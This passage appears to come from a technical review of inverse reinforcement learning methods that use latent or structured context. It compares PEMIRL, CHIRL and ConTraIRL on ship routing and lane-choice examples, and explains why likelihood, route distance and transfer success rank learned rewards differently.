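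One possible cause is the weight on the term that makes the code informative. To keep training stable, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues set it to 0.01, a tenth of the value Yu and colleagues used in the original PEMIRL experiments. Raising it to 0.1 improved the predictions by about 6%, but they were still worse than the shared network's. Although this check used one training run and ten test ships, it weakens the case that real captains have no hidden preferences, because a method that misses a planted preference may also miss a naturally occurring one.

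The useful hidden context may also change during a voyage rather than being fixed for each ship. With every move weighted equally, a recurrent network given the voyage so far assigned the actual move a typical probability of 44%, compared with 22% for the shared reward. Part of this advantage may come from information about the ship's heading, which the state omits.

The study compares a network with latent context to one without it, on one kind of problem. Both networks received the ice, the route and the facts about the ship as ordinary inputs, and neither had a graph or separate factors. The results therefore support trying observed features before adding a latent code for each ship, but they give no reason to prefer an explicit structure to a latent variable.

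### How fair the other comparisons are

Gao and colleagues left PEMIRL out of the CHIRL tests because they compared only tabular methods, for which they could plan exactly. They also gave context labels to HIRL, which originally inferred the stages of a task from demonstrations. The labels made the methods' information more equal, but they also meant that no baseline had to infer its context.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) compares calibrated features with multi-task training rather than with a latent-variable method. It cites evidence that multi-task training followed by fine-tuning works at least as well as meta-reinforcement learning, but in that setting the agent receives a reward and does not have to infer one. The calibrated-feature method also received answers about single features, while the multi-task baseline had to learn from overall preferences.

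Gui and colleagues made a fairer comparison, but ConTraIRL's largest lead was over TraIRL, whose shared abstraction assumes a fixed goal. PCIL is a more informative comparison because it treats dynamics and goal as one context. On HalfCheetah, ConTraIRL's return exceeded PCIL's by 0.16 of the expert's return with 10% of the target states and by 0.08 with 5%. In simulated feeding, drinking and scratching tasks with new pairings of obstacles and goals, ConTraIRL succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 31% for the best competing method.

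None of these experiments compares a method that specifies how contexts relate with a latent-variable method on the same data. Chen and colleagues' hierarchical method was compared with PEMIRL, but both use latent variables. The closest test comes from work on language models, where Pitis and colleagues' reward model predicted simulated users' choices slightly better from the users' true profiles than from profiles inferred from 32 choices. That comparison measures the accuracy lost by inferring the context, but both versions used the same reward model and neither was given information about how contexts relate.

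Gao and colleagues' junction simulation would be well suited to comparing the methods directly. One learner could have the labels and the graph, another only the labels, and a third a latent code inferred from demonstrations. Training all three on five contexts and testing them on the sixth would also show how well each handles a new combination. The third learner needs a demonstration from the sixth context, so the other two should get it as well to keep the comparison fair.

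### Why the measures rank the rewards differently

The ranking of the Arctic rewards depends on the measure. The log-likelihood in this table weights every move equally. Route distance is the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that either the planned route or the real one strays from the other. For the last column, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues froze each reward, trained an agent on it from scratch, and counted how often the agent reached its destination within 512 steps.

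| Reward | Log-likelihood per move | Route distance | New agent reaches destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, shared | −1.76 | 46 km | 17.5% |
| Network, shared | −1.49 | 947 km | 59.1% |
| Network with latent code | −1.62 | 1,030 km | 59.2% |

Likelihood scores one move at a time, from positions that real ships reached, but a new agent chooses a whole series of moves and can exploit any flaw in the reward.

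Suppose a ship three cells from port can only move ahead or back, and real ships move ahead 88% of the time. If a model predicts each move from its immediate reward, a reward of 2 for moving ahead and 0 for moving back reproduces this figure. An agent that sails straight to port collects a total reward of 6, but one that moves back and forth for 512 steps without arriving can collect 512.

Subtracting 2 from both rewards leaves the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the two. But every move back now has a reward of −2 and every move ahead has a reward of 0, so the best plan is to sail straight to port. Held-out likelihood cannot distinguish the original reward function from the shifted one, although only the shifted one produces an agent that reaches port.

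When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues ran the original PEMIRL code, its log-likelihood of −1.29 was the best of any IRL method they tested, but new agents trained on its reward reached their destination only 35% of the time. This success rate varied greatly between runs, and in one it was 9.3%, about the same as for random moves. The original code also trains its policy to copy demonstrated moves, which probably explains why it predicted them so well.

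The linear reward shows how route distance can be misleading. Its planned routes followed the right corridor but never reached the destination, and a route that stops 46 km short of port can have a route distance of just 46 km. Agents trained on this reward at first reached their destination up to 38.5% of the time, but the rate fell to 17.5% as they learned to linger in high-reward cells.

The networks had the opposite problem. Their planned routes were 12 to 14 times too long, yet new agents often reached port, possibly because a planner finds the highest-scoring route, however strange, while an agent with limited practice may reach port before it discovers a higher-scoring detour.

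The network's representation of the reward affected transfer far more than the latent code. Standard adversarial IRL keeps a potential separate from the reward, and agents trained on its reward reached their destination 80.9% of the time. Adding the latent code changed that rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

### The cost of a wrong structure

Suppose a city reserves a lane for buses at rush hour. A car's reward for using the lane is −9 at rush hour and 1 at other times. If the designer's graph has no arrow from the time of day to the lane reward, the learner has to fit a single reward to both periods. When three-quarters of the demonstrations come from outside rush hour, drivers use the lane in 55% of all demonstrations, and maximum-entropy IRL gives it a reward of about +0.19. A car that maximises this reward always takes the bus lane at rush hour, and more demonstrations would not fix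 this because they would only make the estimate of 0.19 more precise.

Gao and colleagues didn't test CHIRL with a wrong graph, so nobody knows from their results how much a missing arrow costs in practice.

TraIRL's structure allows for changes in dynamics but omits changes in goals. When Gui and colleagues varied the goal as well, it earned only about half the expert's return.

A network can mix factors together even when its design specifies the right ones. A probe identified the goal from ConTraIRL's dynamics code 43.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and the dynamics from its goal code 34.5% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. ConTraIRL still outperformed the methods it was compared with, so partial separation can be useful.

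Rough knowledge of a structure can also help. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) modelled people as planning at several levels, with larger steps made up of smaller ones. This method inferred people's goals significantly better than standard Bayesian IRL, even with only weak prior knowledge of which plans were available. The hierarchy consists of plans, not contexts, so the result may not carry over to a graph like CHIRL's.

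Wrong context labels have different effects in training and in use. Suppose one in ten training demonstrations from keep-right and keep-left countries has the wrong label. For a single choice between lanes, the learner then estimates the reward advantage of the correct lane as ln 9, or about 2.2, when the true value is 10. The learned reward is still higher for the correct lane, but a modest gain in speed could now outweigh the difference. ConTraIRL's performance likewise fell only gradually as more of its factor labels were wrong.

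Even if every training label was correct, a single wrong label after training can reverse the preference and send a car into oncoming traffic.
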